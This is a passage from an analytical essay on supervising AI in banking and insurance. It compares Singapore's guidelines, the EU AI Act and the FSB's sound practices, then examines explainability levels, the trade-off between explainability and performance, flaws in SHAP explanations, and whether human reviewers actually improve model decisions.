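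The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition, so firms gained a year for the second phase. Rahmat Lim lists fairness among the draft's life cycle controls, so the expectations on fairness will probably take effect last, almost ten years after FEAT. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

The EU chose a binding law, the AI Act, that applies to every industry. It addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a biased model can threaten a person's rights in hiring as well as in lending. Crisanto and colleagues identify two uses specific to finance that the Act classes as high-risk, which are credit underwriting and the underwriting of life and health insurance.

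The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set out duties for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most would already be familiar to banks, and the proposal let them make the risk management duty part of their existing procedures under EU banking law. The larger difference is that the Act is legally binding, whereas a bank can decide not to follow a principle.

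The EU's requirements are legally binding, but they will take effect later than Singapore's guidelines. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems and that the first would now apply from 2 December 2027, two months after the first phase of the Singapore guidelines. At the end of 2026, neither set of requirements applied yet to a bank's credit-scoring model, so supervisors in both places still had to rely on older rules.

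### International standards that the authorities hadn't asked for

The authorities in the 2021 paper saw little need for more high-level standards, but Prenio and Yong concluded that there was scope for international ones. These positions are compatible if they concern different readers and different kinds of text. The authorities already had their own principles, whereas Prenio and Yong were thinking partly of countries that had barely begun. Prenio and Yong also expected international bodies to collect specific good practices as these emerged, which would give firms the practical detail they had requested.

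The authorities thought they had enough general texts, but they also wanted international standards to serve as a minimum benchmark. Standards that dozens of countries can accept as a minimum tend to be general. Detailed standards would be more useful to a new supervisor, but harder to agree on while authorities' views were still changing.

In its final report of 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board opted to collect sound practices. It lists 12, four on governance across a firm and eight on managing AI systems from selection to monitoring. Ho Hern Shin, a senior MAS official, led the work, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. After consulting on a draft in June, the Board added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, according to DIGIT.

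In the June draft, the Financial Stability Board called the practices a "menu" and illustrated some of them with cases from financial institutions. This gives supervisors in countries without AI guidance a starting point, and gives firms some of the examples they had wanted since 2021. The practices are voluntary, though Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Orrick (2026) points out that the Board did not develop them for the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Some of the practices would still help with those risks.

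None of the 12 practices has fairness or ethics as its heading. The omission is understandable because the Board concentrates on financial institutions and financial stability, but it means the most prominent international text on AI in finance does not fill the main gap that Prenio and Yong found five years earlier.

### The text of the rules or their application

Much of the disagreement is about whether the gaps are in the rules themselves or in how firms and supervisors apply them. If a bank has never validated its credit model properly, a new law requiring validation adds little, and the supervisor should enforce the existing rule. Better enforcement can't help, however, if the model disadvantages women and the supervisor has no power to object.

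The rule on changes to capital models can still work for AI, but only with guidance on what counts as a significant change. A bank normally needs its supervisor's approval again before it makes one. Prenio and Yong thought it senseless to count every adjustment in a learning model as significant, unless performance or outputs shift significantly. But small adjustments can add up. Suppose a bank retrains its model every week, and each version lowers the average predicted chance of default by 0.02 percentage points. Each change looks insignificant, but after a year an average of 4% has fallen to about 3%, and the bank may hold much less capital. The supervisor can solve this by comparing each version with the one it last approved.

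For reliability and internal governance, the evidence favours clarifying and enforcing existing rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed banks and then drafted guidance largely about AI inventories, risk ratings and controls, which extend familiar risk management. However, some countries lack the rules needed to address discrimination in banking, give customers rights to explanation and appeal, or give supervisors direct power over AI suppliers. Guidance from a supervisor without a mandate in these areas is a poor substitute for such rules.

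Supervisors could test this by publishing what they find when they examine AI models, including whether an existing rule already covered each fault and whether they got it corrected. The most informative comparison would be between countries that explicitly forbid discrimination in lending and countries that don't. If supervisors in both groups corrected unfair models equally often, the wording of the law would matter less than Prenio and Yong believed. If supervisors in countries without an explicit ban found the same faults but could not act on them, the case for changing the law would be strong.

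## Explainability, performance and human review

Prenio and Yong give transparency priority over the other four principles, calling transparent, explainable models the first step towards fixing problems of reliability, accountability and fairness. If nobody can see how a model works, a supervisor will struggle to judge whether its results are reliable or fair. A bank will also find it hard to hold anyone responsible for an error if it can't tell which part of the algorithm caused it.

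"Humans keeping AI in check" mentions one exception, comparing a model's results with a benchmark, but this exception is bigger than the paper suggests. Without knowing anything about a credit model's inner workings, a supervisor could find out that it approves 80% of one group and 50% of another, and could count defaults among the approved borrowers. The results wouldn't show why the gap exists, or how the model would behave in a recession unlike any in its data. So explanations matter a great deal for diagnosing and repairing a model, but a supervisor can detect much unreliability and unfairness without them.

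Prenio and Yong also suggest checking whether non-technical board members understand the general concept of a model, because if they do, supervisors most likely will too. This is a low bar, since a director may understand that a model compares new claims with past frauds without knowing why it flagged a particular claim.

### Four levels of explanation

The French supervisor, the ACPR, tried to be more precise. In its discussion document, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, defined four levels of explanation:

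| Level | Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in outline? | An information sheet, or a record of how outputs vary with inputs |
| 2. Justification | Why did it produce this result? | Simplified reasons, perhaps with an example of what would have changed the result |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Explanatory methods applied to the model, and an analysis of its structure |
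| 4. Replication | How can someone prove that it works correctly? | A line-by-line review of the code, all the data and the model's parameters |

The levels apply to explanations rather than models, so the same model can be explained at different levels. A firm that uses a decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple questions, could give a level 4 explanation that sets out every branch, or a level 1 explanation that states that it uses a decision tree and lists the inputs.

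The right level of explanation depends on the risk and on who needs it. For a model that proposes compensation for insurance claims, Dupont and colleagues suggested level 1 for the customer, level 2 for the insurer's internal controllers and level 3 for an auditor. For a model that calculates solvency margins, they suggested level 4 for the validators but only level 2 for the directors who approve it.

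The ACPR then consulted on the document. Dupont (2020), in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, analysed 26 written responses from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and research institutes. Prenio and Yong report that some firms thought the strictest level, level 4, was unachievable, partly because a firm might need access to a supplier's code. Respondents also doubted the purpose of this level, which some saw as closer to quality assurance than to explanation.

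Those who objected to level 4 had a point, because someone who has checked every line of code and every parameter of a neural network may be sure that the bank built it as specified, and still be unable to tell an applicant why they were refused. Even so, a few respondents wanted level 4 for the teams that validate capital models, and one wanted it for compliance staff who handle asset-freeze alerts. It seems reasonable only for a small number of critical models that a bank has built itself.

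### What a complex model can gain

Prenio and Yong expect a trade-off between explainability and performance because a firm can often improve a model by adding elements that make it harder to explain. Suppose an insurer receives many large claims and many claims within two weeks of the start of a policy. Neither feature is suspicious alone, but a large claim in the first two weeks is. A simple scorecard adds points for each feature separately, so it can't represent the combination unless a developer adds it by hand. A more complex model can learn hundreds of such combinations from the data.

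In an invented example, the insurer has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and compares two models with a policy of flagging nothing:

| | Simple model | Complex model | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 300 | 250 | 0 |
| Frauds among them | 120 | 160 | 0 |
| Honest claims flagged | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Precision (share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) | 40% | 64% | undefined |
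| Recall (share of frauds flagged) | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98% |

Flagging nothing is more accurate than using the simple model, because fraud is so rare. Prenio and Yong use the terms "precision" and "accuracy" loosely. They define precision as the proportion of correctly identified results over all of an algorithm's results, which sounds more like accuracy. In a fraud example from EIOPA, they use "prediction accuracy" for the number of frauds detected, which is closer to recall. An insurer that chose a model using the wrong definition could end up with a useless one.

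The complex model is better on every measure, and half as many honest customers come under suspicion. The EIOPA report points out that an unjustified investigation is time-consuming and stressful, especially for someone who has just had an accident. Requiring the simple model for the sake of transparency would put 90 more honest people through such an investigation.

### Whether to accept the trade

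EIOPA's group wants insurers to strive for explainable models, particularly in high-impact uses. According to Prenio and Yong, it prefers such models even when they perform less well. Without an explanation, a customer who is refused cover can't correct a mistake or make an informed choice, and the insurer may not know in which circumstances its model goes wrong. The group accepts that fraud suspects need not receive detailed explanations, but investigators must be able to understand why the model flagged a claim. Where no explainable alternative exists, as with images or free text, insurers can compensate with measures such as closer human oversight.

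Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who include the two who wrote the 2021 paper, are more permissive. They would first require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under a variety of conditions. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the normal standard of explainability. In return, the firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically in extreme situations. For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

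The paper is more cautious about regulatory capital, where a bank benefits from a low figure. A supervisor might allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. If the standard method gave €100 million and the floor were 80%, the bank would need at least €80 million, however low its model's estimate. The floor would limit the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, but it would also give banks less reason to build a better one.

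Some authorities are far less flexible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which considers a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. That standard would be hard to apply in Britain, where half of the firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

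In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board leaves the choice to firms. It says they should understand how explainable different types of AI are and, "if appropriate and feasible", adopt more explainable AI or consider compensating controls.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the premise that firms usually have to choose between explainability and performance. Prenio and Yong cite her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, only for the distinction between explaining an opaque model afterwards and designing one that people can follow from the start. Rudin also argues that developers should use the second kind for high-stakes decisions. One of her reasons, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, is that an explanation produced afterwards can misrepresent the model. In the fraud example, a developer who found the suspicious combination could add it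 to the scorecard as a rule and might recover much of the lost performance.

### The size of the gap in credit scoring

The evidence for a trade-off on loan data is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who tested 41 classification methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A 4-point gain means that a model that ranked 75 out of 100 such pairs correctly would rank 79 correctly. That could be worth a lot of money to a large lender, but it is a much smaller improvement than the one in the invented fraud example.

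Developers have since found ways to narrow the gap. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) trains an opaque model on all the available variables, identifies the ones that contribute most, and then trains interpretable models on those alone. It reports that the resulting models are both transparent and accurate. Another approach is to add a complex component to an interpretable scorecard. The scorecard stays readable, but applicants whose results depend on the added component still lack a simple explanation.

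AUC also omits information that a bank needs. A model could rank every borrower correctly and still put all the chances of default at half their true level, which would lead the bank to underprice loans and hold too little capital. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses a better design. It compares scorecards, decision trees and the ensemble method XGBoost on a public loan dataset, and scores each on ranking, on whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and on the usefulness of the resulting decisions.

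Rudin is therefore right that nobody should assume a large trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in credit scoring, but the 2015 benchmark is a reason not to assume there is none. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that complex models may not always predict better. Their proposal to test each complex model against simpler ones is sensible however large the trade-off is, provided that the simpler ones are good. A fair test would use an interpretable model that a team had spent three months on, rather than a scorecard from 1995.

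### When an explanation misleads

If a firm chooses an opaque model, it will probably rely on methods that explain results afterwards. SHAP, one of the most common, divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds when the inputs enter the calculation in different orders.

Suppose a fraud model gives an ordinary claim a 2% chance of being fraudulent, an early claim 4%, a large claim 3%, and a claim that is both early and large 15%. Earliness adds 2 points if it is counted before size and 12 if it is counted after, so its average contribution is 7 points. Size adds 1 or 11 points, an average of 6. These contributions correctly add up to the 13 points between 2% and 15%. But an investigator who reads that earliness contributed 7 points might expect a small early claim to score 9%, when the model would give it 4%. The explanation hides the effect of the combination, and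 capturing such effects was the reason for using a complex model.

EIOPA's group also points out that SHAP's sampling method assumes the inputs are independent, which income and debt plainly aren't. Respondents to the ACPR's consultation had seen methods give radically different explanations for two almost identical cases, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

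A counterfactual explanation tells the customer what would have changed the result, such as €3,000 less debt, and is easy to check by running the model again. Several respondents disliked the idea because lenders keep the details of their scoring secret so that applicants can't tailor false information to it. But another thought counterfactuals protect trade secrets because they reveal so little of the model.

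### What reviewers add

EIOPA's group and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues both look to human oversight to make up for weak explanations. But Dupont and colleagues observe that a reviewer has to understand the reasons for a decision to replace it with a better one. Human review is therefore likely to work worst on the models that are hardest to explain, where firms most need it as a substitute.

The main argument for human review is accountability. Prenio and Yong accept that people also make errors and have biases, but argue that they "can be held unambiguously accountable". Experts can also spot obvious mistakes. EIOPA's group insists that no model should label a customer a fraudster without staff involvement, since the insurer has to prove fraud.

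Accountability can also make reviewers worse at their job. Dupont and colleagues warn that a reviewer who overrules a correct result may be liable for the error, while one who approves a wrong result can blame the model, so agreeing is safer. Reviewers may also have biases of their own, and Prenio and Yong see some irony in using people to guard against flaws that the model learned from people. A reviewer might even give the customer a reason that had nothing to do with the model's result, so the ACPR's document recommends that staff not write the algorithm's explanations. Respondents to the consultation disagreed on whether firms should encourage staff to challenge an algorithm at all, because some thought overrides would create more risk than they removed.

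The sceptics could be right. Suppose a credit model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also overrules 5% of the 900 right ones, which is 45. The bank ends up with 105 errors, five more than without the review. The reviewer's task becomes harder as the model improves. If only 50 recommendations were wrong, overruling 5% of the right ones would add about 48 errors, so the reviewer would have to correct nearly all 50 to reduce the total.

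The Basel requirement to track overrides therefore seems wiser than the newer guidance on AI, which is mostly based on the assumption that human intervention helps. A bank could use a log of overrides to estimate whether its reviewers improve decisions. The log would be incomplete, because the bank can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, but it can track the loans that reviewers approved despite a model output favoring refusal.

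### Missed cases and machine speed

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can clear innocent customers but can't find the frauds the model missed. In the earlier example, the complex model leaves 40 frauds among 9,750 unflagged claims. An insurer that investigated 500 of those claims at random would find about two frauds.

One of the ACPR's workshops dealt with this problem in monitoring payments for money laundering. A machine-learning model had taken over part of front-line staff's work, which made it harder to know what the new process missed. The firm therefore had some of these staff keep labelling transactions by hand alongside the model, which also supplied new training data. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about such parallel checks because the checks are expensive and difficult to run.

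The speed of an AI system also limits how much people can review. At half an hour each, the 250 flagged claims would take 125 hours, which a small team can manage. If an AI agent approved 50 payments a minute and each check took a minute, the bank would need 50 people working without a break. A human-in-the-loop, who intervenes in individual decisions, would then be practical only for exceptions. Other payments would need a human-on-the-loop, who sets limits on amounts and recipients beforehand and examines samples afterwards, with a circuit breaker to stop the system if something goes wrong in between. The Financial Stability Board's draft is consistent with this approach, since it calls for oversight suited to a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability as well as its risk.

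Both disputes depend on quantities that firms could measure. A bank can find out how much performance it would lose by choosing an explainable model if it gives a capable team the time to build the best interpretable model it can, then compares that model with the complex one on the bank's own data. It can test its reviewers by slipping 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into their normal work and counting how many of these they overrule and how many correct recommendations they reject. A supervisor could ask for both results before accepting human review as compensation for an opaque model.
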